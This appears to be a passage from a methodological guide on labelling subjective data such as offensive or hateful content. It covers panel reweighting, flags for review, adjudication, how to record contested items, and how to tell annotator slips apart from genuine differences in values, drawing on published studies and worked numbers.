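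Eckman and colleagues take the comparison of versions A and B as evidence that separate questions produce better data, since people given a list may tick one box and move on. Kern and colleagues are more cautious. They say that no version was clearly better and that seeing both labels together may lead annotators to exaggerate the difference between them. Without an answer key, a higher rate of "offensive" labels could mean that annotators were more attentive or that the layout had lowered their threshold. Kern and colleagues suggest using several layouts within one project, so that the labels don't all depend on the same one.

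Item order can matter too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became slightly less likely to label statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Showing each annotator the items in a different random order prevents the same items from always coming last.

### Reweighting an unbalanced panel

People who choose to do annotation work may also judge differently from people who don't. Eckman and colleagues suggest that a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, for example, may be keener than most people to label photographs of possible violations, and quicker to see a violation in them. Beck notes that a panel doesn't always need to resemble the population, since many projects don't aim to measure opinion, but that a heavily skewed panel can distort a model meant to reflect a society's values.

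Survey researchers correct for a skewed sample with weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the standard formula to annotators:

weight of a group = its share of the population / its share of the panel

If half the population are parents but only three of the nine annotators on a panel are, each parent gets a weight of 0.50/0.33 = 1.5, and each of the other six annotators gets 0.50/0.67 = 0.75.

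| | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-parents (weight 0.75) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Three parents (weight 1.5) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unweighted total | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Weighted total | 3 | 3.75 | 2.25 |

The plurality changes from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", although nobody has changed their vote. The new result is fragile, because three people now carry half the weight. If one of the two parents who chose "acceptable" had chosen "depends", that answer would have won.

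Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation based on the tweets from Kern and colleagues' experiment. They invented two equally common types of people, one more likely to find a tweet offensive, and compared classifiers trained on balanced and unbalanced panels. They corrected an unbalanced panel, which had six labels from one type and three from the other, by duplicating each of the three labels.

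For offensive language, classifiers trained on unbalanced panels gave probabilities further from the share of people who found each tweet offensive, and the gap grew as the two types of annotator became more different. Copying the missing type's labels reduced the error to about that of the balanced panel. The classifiers' yes/no accuracy hardly differed, so a team that checked only the winning labels could have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying didn't help across the full set of tweets, but there were signs of improvement on the tweets that divided annotators most evenly.

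The simulation's conditions were favourable to weighting, because annotators differed systematically only by type and Eckman and colleagues knew everyone's type. People running a real project have to guess which characteristics matter, collect them from annotators who may not answer truthfully, and find reliable figures for the population. National statistics can give the share of parents, but not the share of people who put privacy before safety. Weighting by age and gender will not correct an imbalance in values if those values are unrelated to age and gender, as the study of "cancelling" found for its own annotators.

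Weights also can't add a group that is missing. If no parents label an item, there are no parents' votes to weight. This will happen often even when the project employs plenty of parents. If a third of its annotators are parents and it assigns three people at random to each item, about 30 per cent of items will have no parent's vote. For a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators, the figure is 73 per cent.

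Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* that machine-learning teams typically don't correct unrepresentative panels, and that large projects commonly collect about three labels per item. They also describe a survey method that estimates each group's opinion with a statistical model and then weights the estimates by the groups' shares of the population. A project could use this method to fill in a group's missing votes, such as those of parents, from the group's answers to similar items, but these would be predictions rather than votes that parents had cast.

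Before calculating weights, the project has to decide which population the panel should match. A position paper by Eckman and colleagues leaves open whether this should be the people who use a model or the people it affects. For a filter that handles parents' requests to read their children's messages, the people affected include the children, and weighting a panel of adults cannot make it represent them.

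## Which items a review flag catches, and what review does to them

After the votes are counted, a project can accept most of the results and flag the rest for review. Reviewing every item would cost too much, so the project needs a rule for choosing which items to flag. It also needs some idea of how review will affect a dispute about values.

### What can set off a flag

The simplest triggers use only the vote counts. For panels of five, three common triggers give these results:

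| Votes | Exact tie | No majority | Margin of 20 points or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| 3-1-1 | no flag | no flag | no flag |
| 3-2 | no flag | no flag | flag |
| 2-1-1-1 | no flag | flag | flag |
| 2-2-1 | flag | flag | flag |

A project can also replace the margin with entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes spread over the labels.

Flags for ties or missing majorities catch few items when three people vote. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each of 243 items. They all agreed on 165, split two to one on 67 and chose three different labels on 11. A no-majority flag would catch only those 11 items (4.5 per cent), while a flag for any dissent would catch 78 (32 per cent). Of the 84 items about whether an agent's action was safe, 14 had a dissenter and none had a three-way split. In *SafeTutors*, 152 of 3,600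 items (4.2 per cent) had three-way splits, a share close to *AURA-Eval*'s 4.5 per cent.

A project might also use models to flag items for review, such as those where a classifier has low confidence in its leading label or where several language models disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models' safety labels on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot answers, and found that each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the samples.

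The risk is that models will agree where people don't, as *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), on content moderation, treats a lack of disagreement among models as a possible failure. It uses the pattern of their disagreement to predict when human review may be useful, without equating that disagreement with differences in people's values.

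An annotator's "unsure" could also trigger a review flag, but people are not very good at predicting disagreement. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowd workers whether most people would agree with their labels. On a task with written definitions, the workers' balanced accuracy was 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50. On judging sarcasm, they did not do significantly better than chance. Fewer than 1 per cent expected most people to disagree with them. An "unsure" may be worth following up, but its absence is only weak evidence that others would agree with the label.

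Annotators can also object after the vote. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), each annotator reviewed the majority labels and flagged any they rejected. A group then discussed these, along with every sample on which all the annotators had disagreed. Flagging in this way can catch a two-to-one vote that the dissenter feels strongly about and miss one where the dissenter clicked the wrong box.

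### How often a flag is wrong

A flag is a test, so it produces false alarms and misses. Suppose its purpose is to find questions on which a population is closely divided, and it fires whenever the margin is 20 points or less. With two labels and annotators picked at random, it fires this often:

| Division of opinion | 5 votes (3-2) | 15 votes (9-6 or closer) | 25 votes (15-10 or closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
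| 50-50 | 62.5% | 70% | 77% |
| 60-40 | 58% | 56% | 56% |
| 70-30 | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| 80-20 | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| 90-10 | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

With five votes, the flag misses more than a third of evenly divided questions, because the panel happens to vote 4-1 or 5-0. It also catches nearly half of the questions divided 70-30. More votes mainly reduce these false alarms. They make little difference for questions divided 60-40, because that division is exactly at the threshold.

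A review flag produces many false alarms when most items are not close. Take 2,000 items, of which 200 divide people evenly and 1,800 divide them 90-10. Five votes on each would flag about 125 of the divided items and 146 of the others, so more than half of the flagged items would not be close. The project could then collect 20 more votes on each flagged item and keep the flag only if all 25 votes together were 15-10 or closer. That would remove practically all the false alarms and leave about 101 of the 200 divided items flagged. This second round would take about 5,400 votes, compared with 40,000 if every item got 20 more. But it would not catch the 75 divided items that the first five votes missed.

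A flag for exact ties never fires when three people choose between two labels, however divided opinion is, because their votes can only split 3-0 or 2-1. Panels with an even number of members can tie, but ties become rarer as panels grow, even though a larger panel gives better evidence that a question is divided. On an evenly divided question, the chance of a tie is 37.5 per cent with four votes, 25 per cent with ten and 8 per cent with a hundred.

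On factual items, researchers can compare flags with the errors they are meant to find. *SynthAVE* used 21 model judges to check product labels. An expert then checked 400 of the votes, all from cases where the vote matched the product's original label, and overturned none of the 100 unanimous votes and 12 of the 300 split ones. Flagging only the products on which fewer than half of the judges agreed would miss about nine tenths of the known errors. The winning label was right only 65.1 per cent of the time for these products, but they made up just 1.4 per cent of the total and contained about 60 of the 630 votes known to be wrong.

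Kohli's model judges made unanimous mistakes, so unanimity is not always as safe as it was in that audit. Nobody can count errors this way on a value question, so a project can check its flag only against a larger set of votes.

### Discussion when the rules contain an answer

After flagging an item, a project can ask the people who disagreed to discuss it. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowd workers who had given different answers and let them argue in a text chat. In one task, workers used five written rules to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the official guidelines, for example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't count as living in her city.

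The researchers used 23 difficult questions and accepted only workers who had answered all the test questions correctly. Discussion raised the average accuracy of 38 workers by 16.7 percentage points. A comparison group of 12 workers, who saw one written argument from the other side and could then reconsider, improved by 6.8 points. Each discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for each reconsideration. In a second task, a word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

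The rules probably account for much of the gains. In about 70 per cent of all discussions, workers referred to a rule by its short name. The researchers attributed 79 per cent of the answer changes in the first task to a convincing argument and 18 per cent to learning something about the task. For the word puzzle, they had checked beforehand that each question had one best answer, so persuasion usually moved people towards it. If two annotators argue about how much privacy a fifteen-year-old deserves, one may also persuade the other, but nobody can score the change as an improvement. Chen and colleagues recommend discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions, and say that ordinary training data may benefit more from a larger number of noisy labels.

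Schaekermann and colleagues studied which disputes discussion can settle. They used 40 product reviews on which five earlier annotators had split 3-2 over sarcasm, and 40 sentences from a task like the first one in *Cicero*. The study ran in four stages, an hour apart. The 316 workers in the main condition first labelled texts alone. The researchers then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed its text in two rounds. Each member then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". After some workers dropped out, the analysis covered 308 groups, of which 206 still had three members and 102 had two members who disagreed.

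Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 sentences with official answers. Smaller groups of workers who only took a second look, or who also learned how others had voted, did not improve significantly. This suggests that the arguments caused the improvement. However, the researchers left out answers changed to "irresolvable", which may have removed some of the least certain workers from the comparison.

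Whether a group reached agreement depended on the kind of dispute. In the statistical model, if every member attributed the dispute to personal taste, the odds of agreement were almost 90 per cent lower than if no member did. Unclear definitions and contradictory evidence also made agreement less likely. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so a group may have called its dispute a matter of taste because it had failed to settle it.

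Groups whose members had written similar amounts were also less likely to agree, and less likely to be right when they did agree. This surprised the researchers, who noted that people usually consider balanced participation good.

The researchers also tested for conformity. Groups that began split two to one adopted the original majority's label about half the time, which the researchers took as evidence that their method discouraged people from simply following the majority. But the other half included groups that stayed divided as well as groups that the dissenter won over. The result would be the same if all the groups in that half had stayed divided. A better test would measure how often the dissenter's label won among the groups that reached agreement.

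The payment scheme is also a concern, because it promised each member an extra 50 cents for every case in which the whole group chose the expert's answer. This rewards accuracy on factual questions, but on questions about values it would reward guessing what the expert thinks.

### The case for review

Review can remove disagreements that are only apparent. In *ToxiREX*, annotators gave identical answers on 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question, before they reviewed their differences. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could be true together as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective, and each annotator accepted the others' readings as valid. Between 0 and 9 per cent fitted none of the study's other categories, and in these an annotator usually rejected another's interpretation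 outright.

Discussion can also reveal that annotators understand the labels differently. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) used it this way with people labelling hate speech about autism. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021) argue in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* that a dataset meant to serve as ground truth should end with complete agreement. They consider disagreement a sign of a badly designed or described task, unless the project sets out to collect different viewpoints.

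They propose a fixed procedure, which begins with a preparatory step for the research question:

1. Write the task and guidelines.
2. Make sure that all annotators understand the key concepts in the same way.
3. Have each annotator label the items alone.
4. Compare the labels.
5. Find the cause of each disagreement and return to the step that can fix it.

If an instruction was vague, for example, the annotators go back to the first step and rewrite it. After a large change, they will probably have to relabel everything, including the items they had agreed on, because they may have agreed only by misreading the instruction in the same way. Oortwijn and colleagues oppose discarding disputed items because the unclear instruction would remain and could affect other labels. If the annotators still can't settle an item using the guidelines after further research, the dataset is not fit to serve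 as ground truth.

This is sound advice when instructions are unclear. When annotators' beliefs differ, however, the procedure is to specify in the task which point of view they should label from, so whoever writes the task still answers the moral question. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) instead sorts tasks by type. It recommends resolving disagreement about content anyone can observe, but preserving it where people have to draw on their own experiences and beliefs.

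*Judgment Sieve* (2023) tested whether guidelines written by disputing annotators help other people agree. Annotators rated comments for toxicity by marking a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range shows that an annotator is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places show that annotators disagree. On a scale from 0 to 10 for the teenager's messages, an annotator who marks 2 to 8 is unsure. If one annotator marks 1 to 2 and another marks 8 to 9, both are certain and they disagree.

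Separate groups of two or three people discussed disputed comments and proposed rules. New annotators then rated all 50 comments with five added guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Disagreement fell significantly on the five most disputed comments but rose slightly on average across the whole set. Five comments is a small sample, and extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again. This tendency cannot easily explain the whole fall, because disagreement on the same comments did not fall significantly when other annotators saw the message being replied to instead of the new guidelines. Seeing that message did make annotators less unsure.

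The overall effect may have been weak partly because the new rules were narrow or themselves needed interpretation. One guideline said that demeaning or condescending statements were likely to be toxic, but people can still disagree about what counts as condescending.

### The case against review

The usual alternative to discussion is an expert's ruling, which costs more than an ordinary vote and may depend on which expert gives it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reach reliable consensus on whether chatbot answers were therapeutically appropriate. It attributes their disagreement to different clinical frameworks and norms. A project that sent such answers to one psychiatrist would get clear labels, with no sign that another might have chosen differently.

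Reviewers may also apply a category differently from the people whose disputes they settle. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five annotators judged whether 150 passages used moral language to press a point. The two student assistants said yes for 23 and 24 per cent of the passages, while the three experts averaged 38 per cent. The experts agreed with one another more than the students did. They also knew the project's definition better, and it was broader than the everyday one, so they were probably applying it as intended. But if the project had wanted to know what ordinary readers consider moralising, sending disputes to these experts would have made its labels worse.

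A reviewer's values can have a large effect because review concentrates on the items with the closest votes. If opinion is evenly divided on 1,000 cases of parental monitoring and each case gets five votes, about half will come out "unacceptable", and about 625 will be flagged as 3-2 splits. If one reviewer settles the flagged cases and always puts privacy first, all 625 become "unacceptable". About 188 of the other 375, where the panel had a wider margin, are also "unacceptable", so the total share rises from 50 to 81 per cent. The reviewer has had the same effect as a default label, but the result will be described in the dataset as expert adjudication.

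Group discussion spreads this power among more people, but can still hide disagreement. If the two outvoted annotators give way to the other three, the label stays the same and a 3-2 vote becomes 5-0. Someone who sees only the later vote will think the question was easy. The two annotators may have given way because of a good argument, or because they were tired, junior or keen to finish.

### Resolved or overruled?

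The annotators of *X-MuTeST* (2026), a dataset on hate speech in Hindi, Telugu and English, agreed more after extra guidance sessions and a second round of labelling. Higher agreement after review doesn't show whether annotators understood the task better or learned which answers the organisers preferred.

A reviewer would get better evidence by asking the dissenters privately, some time after the discussion, which label they would now choose and why. If a dissenter says, "I hadn't noticed that the school had reported a threat," and now votes "acceptable", the discussion has corrected an oversight. If the dissenter still thinks the act is unacceptable but accepts that the reviewer has to choose something, the reviewer has overruled them. In Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment, workers gave their final answers before seeing those of the rest of the group, which makes it harder to simply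 follow the others.

A second group or reviewer can then judge the same item without knowing the first decision. If both have the same facts and guidelines but reach opposite verdicts, the result depends on who did the review. Two reviewers could agree only because they share the same values, so the second one should come from the side that lost the first vote.

It also helps to ask about the facts separately from the verdict. Three annotators for *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) judged 100 moral dilemmas. They agreed closely on what would benefit the person described (Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on which action to choose (0.32 to 0.36). Explaining the benefits again would probably not settle such a dispute. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. On disputed posts at the boundary between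 hateful and offensive language, pairs who chose different labels shared 0.586 of their highlighted words on average, about the same as the 0.568 shared by pairs who chose the same label. The annotators who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but set different thresholds, although they could still have interpreted those words differently.

*Labels have Human Values* (2026) suggests another check, which is to sort the labels on moral questions by the values behind them and measure how much disagreement remains within each group. A large drop in disagreement is consistent with a dispute about values, but some drop is expected anyway because smaller groups have less room to disagree. A project should therefore compare the observed drop with the drop from random groups of the same sizes.

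### What to record for a flagged item

None of these checks is possible if the reviewer overwrites the original votes. *AURA-Eval* avoids this by storing the final label separately from the annotators' labels, which it does not have to match. A fuller record would also include the reason for the flag and what the reviewer did. The table shows how such a record might look for the teenager's messages and for a second case, in which a mother reads her 19-year-old son's messages.

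| Field | Teenager's messages | Adult son's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Original votes | 2 acceptable, 2 unacceptable, 1 depends | 3 acceptable, 2 unacceptable |
| Trigger | exact tie | margin of 20 points |
| Suspected cause | different weights for privacy and safety | some annotators missed the son's age |
| Reviewer's reason | the guidelines don't say which matters more | the text gives his age, and the guidelines require an adult's consent |
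| Private votes after review | unchanged | 5 unacceptable |
| Final status | contested | resolved as unacceptable |

The project also needs a third status, such as "decided", for items on which it must choose a label even though some annotators still object. A safety filter, for example, has to either block a request or let it through, and the reviewer may have good reasons for choosing one. If these items are marked "decided" rather than "resolved", other teams can find every label that depends on one person's judgement. If that reviewer turns out to always put privacy first, another team can restore the original votes or ask someone else to review the items.

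Reviewers should be allowed to return "Contested", because a reviewer who has to return a label will always find one. The toxicity project that let annotators object to majority labels had a similar status, "No consensus", for cases that its discussions couldn't settle. It had a separate status, "Cannot say", for samples where the annotators agreed that nobody could determine whether the sample was toxic. A "Cannot say" case needs more context, such as who was speaking, but more context may not settle a "No consensus" case. Of the 57 questions with conflicting labels in *SafeTutors*, the senior researcher kept 36 as marked items and removed 21.

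Reviewers could mark items "contested" to avoid difficult work. Oortwijn and colleagues recommend an "ambiguous" option for annotators, but ask them to name the source of the ambiguity so that the option doesn't hide unclear instructions. A contested item should likewise need a suspected cause and a reason before the reviewer can close it. The project should also review a random sample of items that were never flagged, including unanimous ones, and keep the same record for them, so that it can estimate how many divided questions the flag missed.

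## What individual votes reveal that the winning label hides

Besides checking its reviewers, a project that keeps its original votes can find out who disagreed, how often and perhaps why, which it can't work out from the winning labels alone.

### How much a hard label discards

A 5-0 vote and a 3-2 vote for "acceptable" produce the same hard label. Entropy puts a number on the difference between them:

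H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is label k's share of the votes. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A 5-0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 4-1 vote 0.72 and a 3-2 vote 0.97. High entropy doesn't always mean a close result. A 3-1-1 vote has a higher entropy (1.37) than a 3-2 vote, although its winner leads by two votes rather than one.

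Small panels tend to underestimate the entropy of the population's opinion. If a question divides people evenly between two labels, the population's entropy is 1 bit, but the votes of five-person panels have an average entropy of 0.83 bits. If the division is 90-10, the panels average 0.32 bits instead of 0.47.

Entropy also measures how much information each way of storing votes keeps. Suppose five annotators vote independently on an evenly divided question with two labels. Their votes can fall in 32 equally likely ways, so a record of who cast each vote holds 5 bits. The vote count holds about 2.2 bits, and the winning label holds 1. A soft label built from the vote count preserves the size of the minority, but not who was in it or whether the same people dissent repeatedly.

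Two datasets can have identical hard and soft labels but differ in who dissents. Suppose each has 100 items, and five annotators split 4-1 on every item. In the first dataset, the same annotator dissents every time, perhaps because of different values, a misread instruction or a habit of clicking the same box. In the second, each annotator dissents 20 times, as one would expect if the dissents were occasional slips.

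Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose five people rate a comment from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (extremely offensive). Three choose 2 and two choose 5. If a rating of 3 or more counts as a vote for "offensive", the majority label is "not offensive" by three votes to two, although the average rating of 3.2 is above that threshold. The average may not be a better guide, since people can use the scale differently, but the ratings at least show that the two objectors feel strongly.

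In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) urges dataset makers to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of the data. She also recommends collecting annotators' written reasons and marking the items they were unsure about. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) had already called for releasing individual labels.

### What the outvoted labels contain

Pandya and colleagues compared three ways to label posts that might be sexist: using the majority's label, an expert's label, or the minority label, which is the one the fewest annotators chose. The third rule selects judgements that majority voting discards. "Minority" here refers to the votes on a post, not to a demographic group.

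One of Pandya and colleagues' datasets sorts sexist posts from Gab and Reddit into 11 categories. Five of these are harder to spot, including backhanded compliments and condescending advice. Together, the five made up 10.9 per cent of the labels under the majority rule, 12.0 per cent under the expert rule and 26.1 per cent under the minority rule. Pandya and colleagues conclude that minority labels often identify sexism that most annotators overlook.

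These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a rule that picks the least popular label will raise the share of unpopular categories even if every minority vote is a slip. Someone who chose among the 11 categories at random would pick one of those five 45 per cent of the time. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one breakdown, support for mistreating individual women rises from 1.8 per cent of labels under the majority rule to 5.4 per cent under the minority rule, but in another, of the test data, it rises only from 2.8 to 3.9 per cent. The definition of the minority rule also doesn't cover cases where three annotators choose three different labels, which all tie for the fewest votes. The expert's finding that most of the minority labels in a sample had a reasonable justification is better support for the paper's conclusion.

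The outvoted annotators sometimes saw less sexism than the majority. In the second dataset, which consists of tweets, all five annotators agreed on 66 per cent of them. Switching from the majority's label to the minority's raised the share labelled "sexist" from 31.5 to 34.3 per cent. If both figures cover the same tweets, the majority overruled votes of "sexist" on about 54 per cent of the disputed ones and votes of "not sexist" on about 46 per cent.

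### Where people live and what they value

For *D3CODE*, 4,309 people in 21 countries each rated 40 English-language comments for offensiveness. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions and collected at least three ratings per region for each of 4,554 comments. Participants then answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

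Annotators agreed slightly more with others from their own region than with those from elsewhere. The largest relative difference was in Sub-Saharan Africa, where agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.10 with everyone else, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The difference was statistically significant in six of the eight regions, and in three after correction for multiple tests. But agreement was low within every region, at 0.09 to 0.14, partly because the researchers had chosen half of the comments as likely to divide people. An annotator's region is therefore of little use in predicting their vote.

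The researchers also sorted participants into six clusters by their moral concerns. Members of the cluster with low purity scores agreed with one another more than members of any other cluster did, with an agreement score of 0.18. Members of the cluster that had endorsed the questionnaire's statements least agreed with one another less than they did with outsiders. The other four clusters showed no clear difference.

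*D3CODE* lists some comments on which the regional labels split four against four. One of them complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. It was labelled offensive in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, but not in Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa and the two Asian regions. Each region had few votes, so this split is weak evidence of a cultural difference. If a comment divided every region evenly, eight regional majorities would split four against four 27 per cent of the time by chance. The agreement figures for the whole dataset are safer evidence of regional differences than any single comment.

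*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, analysed the same participants to try to explain those differences. Regions still differed after the researchers controlled for gender, age and socio-economic status, and they differed whether or not annotators had received a definition of "offensive". Moral concerns, particularly care and purity, statistically accounted for part of the regional differences. Annotators' own moral concerns affected their ratings more than the typical concerns of their country did.

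This seems to conflict with *D3CODE*, where regions were generally more distinct than moral clusters, possibly because sorting people into six clusters loses much of the detail in their questionnaire answers. The link between values and ratings is also only a correlation, and rating the comments first could have influenced how participants answered the questionnaire. Still, random slips would not correlate with people's concern for purity, so carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement.

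### Disagreement that comes from the text or from mistakes

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, looked for causes of disagreement in the texts being labelled. They calculated the entropy of the labels in three datasets on morals and values, then tested how well features of the text predicted it.

| Dataset | Variation in disagreement explained by the text | Part due to complexity |
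|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Arguments labelled for human values | 2.9% | 2.0% |

Text complexity, including length and readability, was the most important group of features in all three datasets. Disagreement about moral foundations was higher for ironic texts and lower for texts that told a story, perhaps because stories make their moral clearer. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from texts that are hard to interpret.

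The unexplained part doesn't measure differences in values alone, because it also includes mistakes, features of the text that Falk and Lapesa didn't measure, and chance variation from small panels. Their datasets had no information about the annotators, so they couldn't test whether people's own values affected their labels.

Some labels are wrong. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, cite a tweet that reads "no justice, no peace". Annotators labelled it "degradation", the opposite of purity, and "non-moral", but the researchers considered both labels unrelated to the text. They attribute the disagreement about another tweet, which welcomed the arrest of six police officers, to whether annotators supported the police.

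A third tweet, about the death of Freddie Gray after police beat him, received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. These votes have an entropy of 2.52 bits, far higher than a 3-2 vote. But annotators could choose several labels, and a tweet about a death in police custody can express several moral concerns at once, so only "non-moral" contradicts the others. When Mokhberian and colleagues needed a single label for such a tweet, they broke the tie at random.

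They tested two ways to remove noise. One discarded the texts with the highest entropy, which clearly improved a classifier on the Twitter data, helped a little on the Reddit data and did not help on a set of news articles. The other discarded individual labels that didn't fit the texts they were attached to, and it improved the classifier on all three datasets. It used the silhouette coefficient:

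s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, *a* is the average distance in meaning between a text and the other texts with the same label, and *b* is the average distance to the texts with the closest alternative label. A score near 1 means the label fits well, and a negative score means another label would fit better.

The improvement is less convincing than it sounds, because Mokhberian and colleagues removed the poorly fitting labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so many of the awkward cases were missing from the test set. They also compared their classifier with one trained after the same amount of random removal, but random removal leaves the awkward cases in the test set.

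The silhouette coefficient can also make a consistent moral view look like noise. Suppose five annotators label 100 cases of parental monitoring and 100 thefts. All five call the thefts unacceptable, while three call the monitoring acceptable and two call it unacceptable. If the distance in meaning is 0.2 between cases on the same topic and 1 between cases on different topics, the "unacceptable" votes on monitoring score about −0.7 and the "acceptable" votes about 0.7. The "unacceptable" votes would still score about −0.7 if three of the five annotators had cast them, because that label also covers the thefts. The method would therefore discard the votes of those who object to monitoring, even though all five annotators have been consistent.

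### Telling a mistake from a difference in values

Plank calls separating errors from plausible variation an open challenge. No single test can do it, but several together can narrow down the cause.

| Test | Passing slip | Regular misreading | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person again | answer usually changes | answer stays the same | answer stays the same |
| Compare similar items | dissent is scattered | dissent follows a feature such as sarcasm | dissent follows a concern such as privacy |
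| Ask for a reason | annotator withdraws the label | reason rests on a wrong reading | reason accepts the facts but weighs them differently |
| Measure values separately | no link expected | usually no link | link expected |

Asking the same person again can give an estimate of how much dissent comes from slips. Suppose annotators have settled views on items with two labels but click the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. They will give the same answer twice on 82 per cent of items (0.9² + 0.1²), so a project that observes this figure can work backwards to the slip rate. It can then look only at the votes that dissented the first time. A dissent that reflects a settled view will recur 90 per cent of the time, and a slip only 10 per cent. If 70 per cent of the dissents recur, the share v that reflects settled views is:

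0.9v + 0.1(1 − v) = 0.7, so v = 0.75

The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer. It also counts everyone who changes their answer as having made a mistake, although some may be undecided. It can't detect consistent misreadings, such as those of the annotator in Chew and colleagues' example who always missed sarcasm.

To help distinguish carelessness from disagreement, the project could write pairs of cases that differ in one detail. Changing the teenager's name shouldn't affect anyone's verdict, while adding a threat from a stranger might reasonably change it. An annotator who objects to "Emma's" parents reading her messages but not to "Sophie's" parents doing the same is probably being careless. This test compares each annotator's answers with one another, so it doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with the rest of the panel.

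Reasons are most useful when they come from the annotator. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, agreed with Pandya and colleagues' expert in 87 per cent of cases about whether a minority label was justified. But a label that an expert or a model can defend may still have been a slip. For example, one of three annotators decided that a post about women being attracted to "alpha" men made a claim about fixed gender differences. The expert accepted this as a valid reading, though nobody had asked the annotator whether they had read the post that way.

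Projects can also include easy questions to check attention. *D3CODE* excluded anyone who failed any of five control questions based on undeniably inoffensive comments. Such a check doesn't require a correct answer for the disputed comments, but it catches only people who get the easy ones wrong. Measuring annotators' values separately, as *D3CODE* also did, can show that a group's dissent follows a pattern. It can't show whether a particular vote was a mistake, because someone who cares deeply about purity can still click the wrong box.

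### Is majority voting discriminatory?

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation from seven venues and concluded that majority voting is "a primary site of demographic discrimination". They argue that it silences minority perspectives and typically defaults to a Western, White, male point of view.

Majority rule counts every vote equally, so the objection to it must be that equal counting regularly disadvantages some groups. To support this objection, a study would have to show that a group judges differently from others, that it therefore loses votes more often, and that its members are worse off as a result.

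There is good evidence that groups can judge differently. *D3CODE* found regional differences, and Munir and colleagues cite a study by Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) in which annotators were more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. The review also cites *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022), in which changing a panel's make-up altered 14 per cent of toxicity verdicts. The choice of annotators therefore matters, but a changed verdict could be better or worse for the people concerned.

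Davani and colleagues come closer to showing a disadvantage, reporting that a popular toxicity dataset and model matched the views of people from some regions, and with some moral values, better than those of others. This is a kind of unequal treatment, but annotator recruitment could have caused it as easily as the voting rule. Pandya and colleagues, and Falk and Lapesa, did not know which demographic groups the annotators belonged to, so their results cannot show that any such group was outvoted. None of these findings measures harm to people, such as abuse that reached them because a filter had learned the majority's labels.

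Of the 17 works that Munir and colleagues cite for their review's main claim, some concern annotators' demographics or hostile language about autistic people, but others concern making machine translation sound natural, confidence in audio annotation, and sequence labelling. They also say that performance drops for marginalised users when their views are averaged out. One of the two works they cite for this is *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which they later describe as showing that performance scores fall once disagreement is taken into account. As they describe it, the finding is about how to measure performance, not about a particular group.

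The review grouped papers by theme and did not estimate how often majority voting disadvantages anyone. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which would tend to bring in critics of the practice. Majority voting also does not always favour the same group. Davani and colleagues note that the crowdsourced workforce is disproportionately from the Global South, so Western annotators could be the ones outvoted on some projects.

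Majority voting can discriminate against a group that holds a distinct view and makes up a small part of the panel. This is probably common enough to be worth checking for, but the evidence doesn't support calling majority voting discriminatory in general.

### Whether affected groups should have more say

Even a representative panel can outvote the people a comment is about. Suppose those people make up a tenth of the population, and 90 per cent of them find the comment offensive, compared with 30 per cent of everyone else. Overall, 36 per cent find it offensive. A panel of five picked at random will label the comment "not offensive" 75 per cent of the time. Giving the group one of the five places lowers this only to 68 per cent, and a very large representative panel would almost always choose "not offensive".

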